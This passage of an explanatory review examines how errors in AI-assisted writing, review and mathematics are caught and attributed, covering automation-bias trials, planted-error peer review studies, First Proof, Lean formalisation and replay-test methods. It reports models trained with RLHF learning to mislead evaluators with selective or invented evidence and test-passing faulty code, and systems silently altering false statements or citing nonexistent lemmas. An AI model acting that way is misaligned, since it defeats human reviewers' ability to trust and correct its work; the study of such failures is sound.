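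The researchers hadn't planted any errors in the AI text, so the experiment doesn't show that people missed more in it. The human abstracts came from published papers, so the 310 characters of changes to them were probably mostly matters of taste. When the participants didn't know the source, reviewers accepted the edited abstracts from both sources at similar rates, so the AI abstracts may have needed less work.

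### Who gets charged for an error in a newsroom?

*The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (Wang, Lua and colleagues, 2025) is a 14-week study of a student newsroom. Five student journalists turned news articles into short TikTok videos, usually with ReelFramer, a tool that drafted scripts using GPT-4. The students edited the scripts, often changing about half of the text, and performed them on camera. A faculty member, acting as the newsroom's editor, reviewed the finished videos.

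She found 15 major errors, which required the student to reshoot the whole video, and 19 minor ones, which required a partial reshoot. She attributed 11 of the major errors and 15 of the minor ones to the AI. Few of them were false statements. The most common major error was a tone so positive that the news sounded like an advertisement, and the minor errors included awkward phrases such as "a comedy of wonders".

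She attributed each error to whoever had introduced it, which she judged after talking to the student. If a student edited an AI-drafted script and the result contained wrong information, she attributed the error to the AI. Wang and colleagues admit that the student should have caught the error, but reason that it might not have been there if the AI hadn't introduced it.

The rule therefore assigns each error to whoever introduced it and ignores who failed to catch it. Students also missed all 11 major errors attributed to the AI, even though they had read the scripts, edited them and spoken them aloud. When the researchers asked students why they had kept the awkward phrases, the typical answer was "I guess it seemed OK." Other reasonable rules for assigning errors give very different totals.

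| Rule for charging the 15 major errors | Charged to the AI | Charged to the students |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever introduced the error | 11 | 4 |
| Whoever last approved the script | 0 | 15 |
| Everyone who introduced the error or let it through | 11 | 15 |

The first rule suits someone who wants to improve the tool, and the second suits someone training journalists. The third total exceeds 15 because it counts the same error against both parties, which is reasonable if responsibility isn't a fixed quantity to divide between them.

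ReelFramer's designers built it to make news entertaining, so the relentlessly positive tone may have come from their instructions more than from GPT-4. If we held whoever wrote the instructions responsible, we might attribute four of the AI's 11 major errors to the designers instead.

Whatever rule the editor used, these totals don't show that the AI was more error-prone than the students. The students used the AI for 20 of their 26 videos (77%), and the editor attributed 26 of the 34 errors (76%) to it. Because the AI was used for most of the videos, the editor would have attributed most of the errors to it even if its scripts had been no worse than the students' own.

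### Automation bias and anchoring

Wang and colleagues think the students trusted the AI too much, and Biro and colleagues say something similar about the physicians they studied. This is usually called *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, researchers first described it in aviation. It can lead people to accept false output, or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

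*Anchoring* is the influence of a starting point on later judgment. Suppose a surgeon would normally tell patients to wait four weeks before swimming. If he changes "one week" in a draft to "two weeks", the draft has anchored him, even though he disagreed with it. Anchoring should affect him whoever wrote the draft, whereas automation bias depends on trust in the machine and should weaken if he believes a junior colleague wrote it.

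Both lead to light editing, but so does a good draft. To tell the difference, researchers need drafts with known errors and evidence of what the editor would have concluded without the draft. Biro and colleagues had known errors but no replies written without drafts. Sharma and colleagues had answers written from scratch but no known errors, and the studies by Hazra and colleagues and Guo and colleagues had neither. The newsroom's editor identified errors, but nobody wrote the same scripts without the tool. Song and colleagues had both, but for only one invention and six omissions.

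Experiments in which people receive AI advice instead of a draft come closer to measuring what people miss. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other half.

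The trial shows that bad advice leads to worse diagnoses than good advice, even among people who have learned to evaluate AI output critically. But everyone in the trial had AI advice, so it is unclear how much of the gap in scores comes from bad advice doing harm and how much from good advice helping. If physicians working alone would have scored 74%, almost all of the gap comes from the good advice helping, whereas if they would have scored 84%, almost all of it comes from the bad advice doing harm.

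*Augmentation or erosion?* also describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which the effect was much larger. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers scored 82.3% and 45.5%. This experiment had no unaided readings either, but unless those 12 images were far harder than the others, the wrong suggestions must have made readers less accurate. Experience helped, as it seems to have done with the invented splint, but even very experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

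The best evidence comes from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), in which 46 physicians working in dermatology first answered multiple-choice questions alone. Each physician then saw an AI system's answer and the sources it cited, judged whether those sources supported the answer, and could change their own answer. Because the physicians had already answered alone, the researchers could see when someone changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

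In 48 decisions, the physician was right and the AI was wrong. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of them (64.6%). In the other 17 they gave up a correct answer, and they can't have done so because the AI's draft was sound. Chanda and colleagues point out that physicians who deferred indiscriminately would have kept their own answer in almost none of these decisions, so the physicians were exercising some judgment.

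Citations seem to have weakened that judgment. When physicians thought that none of the sources supported the AI's wrong answer, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought that at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The researchers didn't control which sources looked supportive, and physicians who were already leaning toward the AI's answer may have read the sources more generously. Still, the result should worry anyone who treats references as a safeguard, because an editor who confirms that a reference is real and on topic may become more confident in a bad inference.

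It is less clear that the physicians were wrong to defer as often as they did. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the AI's answers. The study's counts imply that the AI was right in about 87.5% of the decisions, so physicians would on average have done better by accepting every answer than they did by using their judgment. Accepting advice from a more reliable source is sensible, and some of the 17 lost answers may have resulted from doing so. But someone who always accepts the AI's answer no longer checks it, so every error the AI makes will go through.

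This experiment can't show whether the physicians would have deferred as readily to a colleague with the same citations, so it doesn't isolate a bias towards machines. It also provides little evidence about anchoring, because the physicians started from their own answers, while an editor normally starts from the AI's.

*From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial that varied when clinicians saw the AI's opinion. Those who saw it before forming their own scored 85% on diagnostic cases, and those who saw it afterwards scored 82%, a difference that could be chance. Clinicians without AI scored 75%. The AI's opinions were evidently helpful on average, so staying close to them would raise scores, and the result doesn't show that anchoring is harmless. A proper test would give people wrong advice, some before they had formed a view and some after.

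## How often do reviewers catch subtle errors?

A reviewer can still catch an error that the editor missed. Researchers measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting known mistakes in a paper and counting how many the reviewers report.

### What journal referees miss

*Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (Godlee, Gale and Martyn, 1998) describes one of two well-known trials that used referees from the *British Medical Journal*. The researchers added eight weaknesses to a paper the journal had accepted and sent it to 420 referees. The 221 who reviewed it mentioned two of the eight on average. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking referees to sign their reports made a difference to how many they found.

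In *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues gave 607 referees three papers in turn, each with nine major errors. The referees found an average of 2.6 in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some received training after the first paper, but it helped only slightly.

A third study used a flaw much like the one in the training report. For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues wrote up a fictitious trial of a migraine drug and sent it to referees for an emergency medicine journal. Of the 203 who reviewed it, 68% didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

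These counts may be a little unfair to the referees, since someone who finds a fatal flaw has little reason to list eight more. But stopping early can't explain why the referees who recommended accepting the migraine paper found only 17% of its major errors, compared with 39% for those who recommended rejection.

Journals use several referees partly to make up for such misses. Referees caught 29% of the major errors in Schroter's first test paper. Three referees with that rate would together catch 64% if their misses were independent. In practice they would probably catch fewer, because referees tend to notice the same things. In all three test papers, the error Schroter's referees reported most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments.

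### A hundred errors in ten psychology papers

AI reviewers now do much better than 29% on some tests. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested eleven AI reviewers on ten psychology papers with ten planted errors each. The reviewers included two commercial review tools and several versions of the same few models. The best, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, the commercial tool Reviewer3, caught 30.

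No human referees reviewed these papers, so the 71% doesn't show that GPT-5.5 finds more errors than people do. The score also depends on how hard the errors were to find. The errors in Litvak's first set were so easy that the models found nearly all of them, and he made the test harder mainly by deleting information from the papers.

Litvak didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5, the best system, made 512 comments and found 71 planted errors, so about one comment in seven matched a planted error. Reviewer3, the worst, found 30 with 125 comments, or about one in four. Many of the other comments may have been right, because the original papers had faults of their own, but an author would have had to read about 51 comments per paper from GPT-5.5 to find out.

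Together, the eleven reviewers caught 93 errors. The seven that none of them caught were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the preregistration details and a statement that the authors had reported every measure and exclusion. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the one that worked. No system flagged either omission. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer certainly would have, though the older trials suggest that many human referees wouldn't.

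### How much does another reviewer add?

If two reviewers each catch 71% of errors and their misses are independent, about 8% of errors (0.29 × 0.29) will get past both, and together they will catch about 92%. Litvak's pool of eleven reviewers did only slightly better, catching 93%. If their misses had been independent, all eleven would have missed the same error only about once in 6,500 errors, given the catch rates he measured.

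The reviewers must therefore have missed many of the same errors. These misses are *correlated errors*, mistakes that tend to occur together because their sources share a cause, so agreement between reviewers is weaker evidence than it seems. One cause is that some errors are harder for everybody to catch. Another is that some of the reviewers were nearly identical. When Litvak ran the same model three times, the extra runs found nothing new.

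Litvak emphasises how little the models overlap, since together they found 22 errors that the best one had missed. That is a large practical gain, so an organisation with one AI reviewer should probably add a different one. But if eleven models agree, it shouldn't treat that as eleven separate pieces of evidence, especially about what a paper leaves out.

Zubeldia and colleagues measured the overlap between pairs of AI reviewers on their astrophysics papers. SKEPTHICAL, their own system, caught 71% of the planted errors, and the coding agent Claude Code caught 61% when given detailed instructions. The correlation between their catches was 0.27, where 0 means that they coincided no more often than chance. The probability that both miss an error is then

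(0.29 × 0.39) + 0.27 × √(0.71 × 0.29 × 0.61 × 0.39) ≈ 0.17.

The first term is the probability if the misses were independent, and the second accounts for overlap between them. With that overlap, the pair would catch about 83% of the errors instead of 89%.

For numerical errors, the correlation between the two systems' misses was close to zero. The systems caught 80% and 91% of these errors, so together they should catch about 98%. Most of the numerical errors that SKEPTHICAL missed were in statements it had never selected for checking, and there was no particular reason for the other system to skip the same statements. Reviewers' misses overlap least when they have different causes, and this matters more than the number of reviewers.

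### Subtle errors and blatant ones

Zubeldia and colleagues also graded their errors by severity. A subtle numerical error might be a second decimal place that differs between the abstract and the body, while a blatant one might be percentages that add up to more than 100. The table shows the average share of errors that AI reviewers caught, leaving out two small models that found almost nothing.

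| Type of error | Field | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Astrophysics | 8.7% | 13.1% | 24.3% |
| Citations | Machine learning | 21.5% | 31.1% | 51.9% |
| Numbers | Astrophysics | 53.6% | 58.7% | 72.0% |
| Numbers | Machine learning | 57.0% | 69.6% | 71.1% |
| Mathematics | Astrophysics | 47.3% | 40.4% | 59.3% |
| Mathematics | Machine learning | 54.8% | 58.5% | 64.4% |
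| General | Astrophysics | 53.5% | 41.0% | 69.3% |
| General | Machine learning | 71.1% | 45.2% | 80.7% |

In the general category, reviewers caught "subtle" errors (typos and repeated words) more often than "clear" ones (mismatches between the methods and the results, or appeals to evidence that didn't exist). They caught fewer than half of the clear errors. So an AI reviewer that reports many typos may still be missing errors that affect the argument.

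The benchmark excludes missing controls, inadequate experiments and questions of interpretation because they are hard to score objectively. The training report's bad comparison group is a flaw of this kind, so a system could do well on the benchmark and still miss that flaw.

Catch rates also depend heavily on the reviewer's instructions. When asked in one sentence to write a referee report on an astrophysics paper, Claude Code caught 29% of the errors. With long, detailed instructions, the same model with the same tools caught 61%. It only read the paper and replied when given the short prompt, but with the detailed instructions it also wrote and ran programs to check the numbers. If an organisation has an AI review its reports using a low-effort prompt, whoever wrote the prompt bears some responsibility for the errors the reviewer misses.

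Short instructions can also backfire by producing more false objections. A 471-word prompt listing the kinds of error to look for raised Claude Opus 4.7's catch rate on the astrophysics papers from 37% to 53%. But the share of its objections to error-free copies that were clearly false rose from 1% to 19%. Most of the extra false alarms concerned mathematics. False alarms waste time, and someone who has dismissed several may dismiss the next objection too quickly.

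### Human and AI reviewers on the same papers

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, May 2026) compares human and AI reviewers directly, though without planted errors. It uses 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, along with the original referees' reports. Three AI models reviewed the same manuscripts. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms on whether each was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence.

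On average, 92% of the criticisms from each paper's best human referee were correct, compared with 86% for GPT-5.2, the strongest of the three models. But GPT-5.2's correct criticisms were more often significant, and 60% of all its criticisms met all three standards, compared with 48% for the best referee. Kim and colleagues probably helped the models by asking them for at most five criticisms per paper, which let them leave out weaker points, while the human referees could write as many as they liked.

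Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly criticized a paper on air quality for ignoring a known bias in climate models, when the paper included an equation and several lines of text correcting for it. The experts recorded 37 comments about this kind of mistake. In other cases, the AI did checks that people skip. It examined the code submitted with one physics paper and found that the code and the text left the central method ambiguous. The expert who rated this criticism said they rarely read submitted code because it takes too long.

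Kim and colleagues also measured how often reviewers made the same criticisms. They paired each criticism from one reviewer with each from another, and about 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers made the same point, compared with 3% for two human referees. These figures exaggerate the difference, because AI reviews averaged about four criticisms and human reviews about nine. Two reviews with two points in common would score 12.5% if each had four criticisms (2 of 16 pairs), but 2.5% if each had nine (2 of 81). Still, some of the experts complained that the three AI reviews repeated one another.

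Only about a quarter of one human referee's criticisms also appeared in another's report on the same paper. A referee who didn't mention a problem may still have noticed it and decided it wasn't worth including. The study can't show how many errors all the referees missed, because nobody knows how many the papers contained.

### First Proof

Mathematics is a hard test for reviewers because one wrong step can ruin an argument that reads well. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians launched First Proof by publishing ten research problems whose solutions they had found but not yet released. According to Scientific American, AI models produced confident proofs of all ten in the organisers' own tests, but only two were correct. A nearly identical proof of one of those two already existed.

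OpenAI tried the problems with an unreleased model. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that at least five of the model's proofs have a high chance of being correct. OpenAI had also thought the proof of problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. The people who missed this error were skilled in the subject and had good reason to look for it. For some of the problems, they had also used their own judgment to choose the best of several attempts, and choosing the most convincing proof this way may select one that is wrong.

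For the second round in June, the organisers ran the tests themselves and recruited 30 expert referees to grade 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. An error counted as minor if a referee was confident that a competent mathematician could fix it without anyone checking the fix. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least one of the four systems passed on seven of the ten problems. The best system passed on six or seven, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, which gives a range because some answers were on the edge of passing.

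The referees repeatedly complained that AI solutions proved the routine steps in great detail and glossed over the hardest ones. Sometimes the justification given for a key claim was "standard arguments", or a citation to a paper that didn't contain the claim.

Problem 3, about weighted sums of biased coin flips, shows how such a gap can survive repeated checking. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro based its proof on two intermediate results, or lemmas, that it attributed to published papers. The papers contained neither lemma, and the first would have settled a form of a conjecture that is still open. A system from UCLA, which calls the same model many times, cost $637 to run on the problem, compared with $16 for the single query. It relied on two very similar lemmas, and the referees found a counterexample to one. The extra work didn't remove the weakness, perhaps because the same model did all of it. Sharing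 a model makes a shared error more likely, but not inevitable. A third system, ProofCouncil, also used mainly ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and all three referees passed its partial answer.

The third round, in October, went much better. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, now built largely on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of ten new problems, that GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven, and that each problem was solved by at least one system. The organisers had introduced negative marks for wrong answers, so a system could score higher by declining a problem than by answering it wrongly. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), a system called Siege, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, declined five problems and got three of the other five right.

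AI has since solved problems that mathematicians had not. In November 2026, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* lists their computer-checked proof. A month earlier, OpenAI had released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that four days later OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, and notes that repairs are normal in frontier mathematics.

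The models fail on many problems. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems to produce its 372 results. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem for each model. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none.

Reviewers now struggle partly because there is so much to review. Thirty experts needed two days to review the 39 solutions in the second round. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called grading AI proofs "kind of a painful, thankless task" in Scientific American. At that pace, the same thirty people would need almost three weeks to review 372 results, assuming they were experts in all the relevant fields.

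### Training on approval

Reviewers may also influence which errors language models make. Companies train the models partly on human judgments, rewarding answers that people rate highly. If a rater misses an error, the wrong answer gets the same reward as a correct one.

Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 60 are correct, 20 contain obvious errors and 20 contain subtle ones. A rater spots every obvious error and half of the subtle ones, so she catches 30 of the 40 wrong answers, or 75%. She approves the other 70 answers, ten of which are wrong. If training makes the model write more answers like those 70, its error rate falls from 40% to about 14%. But all the remaining errors are subtle, so the same rater will catch only half of them.

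In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard training method, to train models to answer questions about long stories and write computer programs. They then gave people between three and ten minutes per answer to judge whether it was correct. The training didn't make the models better at the tasks, but people approved incorrect answers more often than before, by 24 percentage points on the stories and 18 on the programs. The models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

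No one had told the models to mislead anyone. But the models were small by today's standards and the evaluators had little time, so the effect may not be the same size for current systems or for a referee who spends a week on a proof.

The First Proof solutions have the pattern that training on approval would produce, with careful detail where a reader can easily follow and vagueness at the difficult step. This doesn't prove that training caused the pattern, because a mathematician who can't do the hard step will often write the same way, and the referees didn't compare models before and after such training.

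Rewarding admissions of failure should discourage bluffing. First Proof's negative marks do this in a test, because a bluff that the referees catch scores lower than a blank answer. But if the referees rarely caught wrong proofs, bluffing would still score higher on average than leaving the answer blank.

### What a machine-checked proof leaves open

Mathematicians can remove much of this problem by writing proofs in a language such as Lean, in which a computer checks every step. If a step is missing, the check fails, however fluent the accompanying prose is. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026) reports a system that resolved nine of 353 open Erdős problems this way. Even a basic version, in which a model wrote attempts until one passed Lean's check, solved the same nine, though it cost more on the hardest ones.

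Lean guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a reviewer still has to check that the formal statement means what the original did. Leech and colleagues point out that 42% of OpenAI's 372 results came with a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Checking this is much less work than checking a long proof, and the Riemann hypothesis is short enough for many experts to compare its formal and original statements.

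AI models also do much of the translation into Lean. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight translation systems, four of them models trained specially for the job. The researchers took steps from mathematical arguments that people had already checked and altered each one to make it wrong. Each system translated both versions into formal statements, which an automated prover then tried to prove or refute. A faithful translation of a wrong step should be false, so if the prover could prove the translation, the system had turned the wrong step into a true theorem. The researchers call this silent correction.

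In one of their examples, the correct argument assumes that 3ˣ = 5 and arrives at 45, while the altered version has 51. A specialised system called Kimina translated the false step into Lean but declared *x* to be a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an assumption that can't be true, so Lean would accept a proof that the answer is 51. Given the correct version, Kimina had properly allowed *x* to be any real number.

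All four specialised systems silently corrected errors at high rates, and those best at translating valid steps were the most likely to do it. The general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did so much less often. A system that has learned to produce provable statements might well keep producing them when the input is wrong, though the benchmark doesn't test how training caused the difference. The benchmark also understates the problem, because the prover sometimes fails to settle a statement, and a translation can have the correct truth value but still mean something different from the original.

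Silent correction matters most when people use Lean to look for mistakes in a model's reasoning. They see that every step passed, but one of those steps is not what the model wrote. In *BrokenMath*, models asked to prove a false theorem sometimes proved the true one without saying so. Silent correction hides an error in much the same way, and Lean's check also makes the flawed reasoning look verified.

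Formal proof would help even less with the training report. Someone could prove in Lean that if the trainees and the comparison group would have earned the same without the course, then the difference in their earnings is the effect of the course. The report would still be wrong, because the two groups were different to begin with.

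## How can an error be traced to the prompt, the model or the editor?

Suppose the city notices that its training report compared the wrong groups. The prompt implied that earnings had risen, the model made the bad comparison, and the editor let it stand. The city wants to know how much each of these mattered, because it could teach its analysts to write better prompts, buy a better model or give its editors more time. The saved prompts and drafts show what happened and in what order. To find out what would have happened otherwise, an investigator has to change the prompt, the model or the editing and redo the work, as in a replay test.

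### How to run a replay test

The investigator starts by looking for the first faulty step. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example from a team of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. The team had to find the two birthplaces of US presidents that lie farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but an agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the wrong pair went into the final answer. That agent introduced the error, and any agent that later repeated the wrong pair only passed it on.

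*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the origin of a failure, which is the first faulty step that led to it, from the decisive step, which is the one whose correction would have prevented it. These may be different steps. In the case of the training report, if the model would have made the bad comparison even in answer to a neutral question, then correcting the loaded prompt would not have prevented the failure, and the decisive step was the draft.

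The investigator then has to define the error clearly enough for someone to recognise it in a new draft, because the wording will differ each time. For example, the definition could be "the report credits the course with an earnings gap between groups that were never comparable". The person scoring the new drafts shouldn't know which version of the process produced each one.

Next, the investigator changes one contribution and leaves the others alone. To test the prompt, she replaces the loaded question with a neutral one. To test the model, she gives the original prompt to a different model, and to test the editor, she gives the original draft to a different editor. People and models must then redo everything that came after the change. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) explains that editing what an agent has been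 told, while keeping the results of the original mistake, measures only the direct effect of that information. Measuring the whole effect requires a rerun from before the mistake. If the investigator corrects the prompt but leaves the old draft in the conversation, the model may copy the bad comparison from the draft, which would make it seem that the prompt didn't cause the error.

Finally, she repeats each version many times, including the original one, and compares how often the error appears.

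### Why one rerun proves little

Say the original process produces the bad comparison 60% of the time. The investigator corrects the prompt, reruns the work once and gets a sound report. She would have had a 40% chance of that result even if the correction had no effect.

Restoring everything from a saved copy may not remove this randomness. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment where an agent's tools sometimes fail at random. They saved the environment partway through 24 runs, restored exact copies and let a fixed program, with no AI model involved, finish the task. When tools failed 5% of the time, 9 of the 24 restored runs went differently from the original. When tools failed 20% of the time, 20 of the 24 did. Yet five copies of the same saved state always agreed with one another, so an investigator who compared only the copies would have thought the replay was perfect.

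The differences arose because the saved files did not record how far the computer had got through its sequence of random numbers. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that position too, the differences disappeared. They had never changed the final result, because the program could retry a failed call, but a model that changes its plan after a failure might produce a different result.

Most people who use a commercial model can't restore its random state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests, with the same random seed, to a model hosted by another company. None of the four repeats they could compare matched the earlier output. Four is a tiny sample, and the provider may have ignored the seed. Still, an investigator should expect reruns to vary and measure how much they vary when nothing has changed.

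The number of runs needed grows quickly as the difference in error rates shrinks. If correcting the prompt cuts the error rate from 60% to 24%, 100 runs of each version are enough to measure that 36-point drop to within about 13 points. Telling a 36% error rate from a 30% one takes at least 500 runs of each.

### Why nobody can rerun the editor

A model starts a new conversation without any record of the last one, but an editor who has just learned that the training report compared the wrong groups will look for that mistake in every draft. She also knows that someone is checking her work. Catching the error now is therefore no evidence that she would have caught it the first time with a little more care.

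The investigator can give the original draft to other editors who haven't heard about the case. This measures what similar editors tend to do, but the original editor may be better or worse. The investigator can also wait a few months and plant similar errors in the original editor's ordinary work. This measures her habits, but it can't show how tired or rushed she was when she edited the draft.

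Both options take a lot of work. An experiment with eight versions of the process and 100 runs of each needs 800 edited drafts. A model can write the drafts overnight, but people have to edit all of them.

### An invented example with three contributors

If the city paid for this experiment anyway, it would test a corrected prompt (P), a better model (M) and a careful editor (E). The corrected prompt asks whether the scheme raised earnings and whether the data can show it. The table gives hypothetical results for how often the bad comparison survives into the finished report.

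| What the city changes | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| P | 24% |
| M | 36% |
| E | 30% |
| P and M | 12% |
| P and E | 12% |
| M and E | 18% |
| P, M and E | 6% |

On its own, the corrected prompt removes 36 points of error, the better model 24 and the careful editor 30. These add up to 90 points, but the error rate was only 60% originally, and all three changes together remove 54. The sum is too high because it includes some errors more than once. A report that either the corrected prompt or the careful editor alone would have fixed is in both totals.

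The *Shapley value* deals with this overlap. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide what a group gains by cooperating. When the three corrections are made one after another, the further reduction each one brings depends on the order. Each correction is therefore credited with its average reduction across all possible orders.

| Order of correction | Prompt | Model | Editor |
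|---|---|---|---|
| P, M, E | 36 | 12 | 6 |
| P, E, M | 36 | 6 | 12 |
| M, P, E | 24 | 24 | 6 |
| M, E, P | 12 | 24 | 18 |
| E, P, M | 18 | 6 | 30 |
| E, M, P | 12 | 12 | 30 |
| **Average** | **23** | **14** | **17** |

In the third row, for example, the better model comes first and lowers the rate from 60% to 36%. The corrected prompt then lowers it to 12%, and the editor lowers it to 6%. The reductions in every row add up to 54 points, so the averages do too. The remaining 6% of reports still contain the error after all three corrections, and those errors are not attributed to any of the three.

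These shares describe the process over many reports. In the one report the city received, a neutral prompt might have prevented the error or had no effect, so the shares don't mean that the prompt was 43% responsible (23 of the 54 points) for that report.

Shapley values are also a poor guide to what the city should buy. If the city has already corrected its prompts and trained its editors, a better model will lower the error rate by 6 points, from 12% to 6%, although the model's Shapley value is 14. For spending decisions, the city should look at how much each remaining change would lower its current error rate.

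### The standard of conduct inside the calculation

The experiment needed a standard for how careful a "careful editor" is. In the table of error rates, she catches half of the errors that reach her, whatever the prompt and the model. The calculation would be just as easy with a different standard.

| Share of errors a careful editor catches | Prompt | Model | Editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 26.5 | 16 | 8.5 |
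| Half | 23 | 14 | 17 |
| Three quarters | 19.5 | 12 | 25.5 |

The editor's share triples from the first row to the last, taking her from the smallest contributor to the largest, even though she did the same thing in all three cases. The only difference between the rows is the imaginary person the calculation compares her to.

The prompt has the same problem. The corrected version could just drop the assumption that earnings rose. It could also tell the model to compare trainees with people who had similar earnings before the course, which would probably prevent far more errors and so increase the prompt's share. But an analyst who knew to write that would hardly have needed the model's help with the comparison. The result also depends on whether the "better model" is the best in existence or the best the city could afford.

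An investigator who judges an editor by what editors normally do has still chosen a standard, and often a lenient one. Most of the physicians in the patient-message experiment missed each serious error, so by that standard, a physician who missed one did nothing unusual. The student newsroom that attributed each error to whoever introduced it avoided choosing a standard only because it never asked what a careful student would have caught.

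So the city has to settle what it was entitled to expect from its editor before it can begin the calculation. That depends on her duties, her training and how much time she had.

### When either of two checks would have been enough

Shapley values are awkward when an event has more than one sufficient cause or more than one missed remedy. Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, instead count how many other things would have had to be different for one person's action to decide the outcome. If that number is *N*, the person's *degree of responsibility* is 1/(*N* + 1). If the person's action was not a cause, it is 0.

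Their main example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each person who voted for him has a degree of responsibility of 1, because any one of them could have changed the result. If he wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before a single vote could change the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. The same calculation would apply to an editorial board that votes unanimously to publish a flawed report.

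Suppose the training report passed through an editor and a reviewer. Either would have stopped it by checking the comparison group, but neither checked. If the editor had checked, the report would have been stopped whatever the reviewer did. Nothing else has to change for her omission to matter, so her degree of responsibility is 1, not a half. The reviewer's is also 1, for the same reason. Adding a third person who skipped the same check would not lower either degree.

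In the opposite situation, either of two faults would have produced the error by itself. Perhaps the loaded prompt would have led even an excellent model to make the bad comparison, and the weak model would have made it even with a perfect prompt. Both faults must be corrected to prevent the error, so each has a degree of 1/2. A replay test that changed only one thing at a time would miss both faults, so it is worth testing the changes in combination as well.

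The Shapley value assigns each party half in both of these situations because it always divides the total. Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to 1, which fits the argument of Baum and colleagues that responsibility isn't a fixed amount to share out.

Chockler and Halpern's measure also covers cases where a backup would have caused the same outcome. In an example they borrow from the philosophical literature, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Billy never misses, so the bottle would have broken without her. They give Suzy a degree of responsibility of 1/2 or 1, depending on how they model the throws, and Billy 0. Similarly, if an editor deletes a crucial caveat that the director would have deleted the next day, the editor is a cause of its absence and the director is not.

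People's judgments seem to follow this pattern fairly well. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game. Chockler and Halpern's measure was better at predicting how participants assigned responsibility than either a test of whether one person's answer changed the outcome or a rule based on how far off each player's count was.

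None of this depends on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a *degree of blame*, which is the degree of responsibility a person should expect to bear, given what she believed before acting. If the editor believed that one draft in ten had a serious flaw and that the reviewer would catch 80% of those, she would have put the chance that skipping her check would let an error through at 0.1 × 0.2, so her degree of blame is 0.02. But perhaps she should have known that 40% of such drafts were flawed and that reviewers catch only about 30% of serious errors, roughly the share journal referees caught in the older trials. Her degree of blame would then be 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28.

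Chockler and Halpern say that what a person believed and what they should have believed can both matter in law, and they leave it to the court to decide which to use. In their example, a doctor who doesn't know about a drug's side effects has no blame given what he believed, but a great deal given what he should have looked up. The second judgment again depends on a standard of conduct, in this case a standard for what a person ought to know.

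### How well can AI find the decisive step?

Reruns take time and computing power, so many researchers have tried using a model to read the record of a failed run and identify the step that caused the failure. They call this *automated failure attribution*. Nearly all of this work concerns AI agents, whose messages and actions can all be logged.

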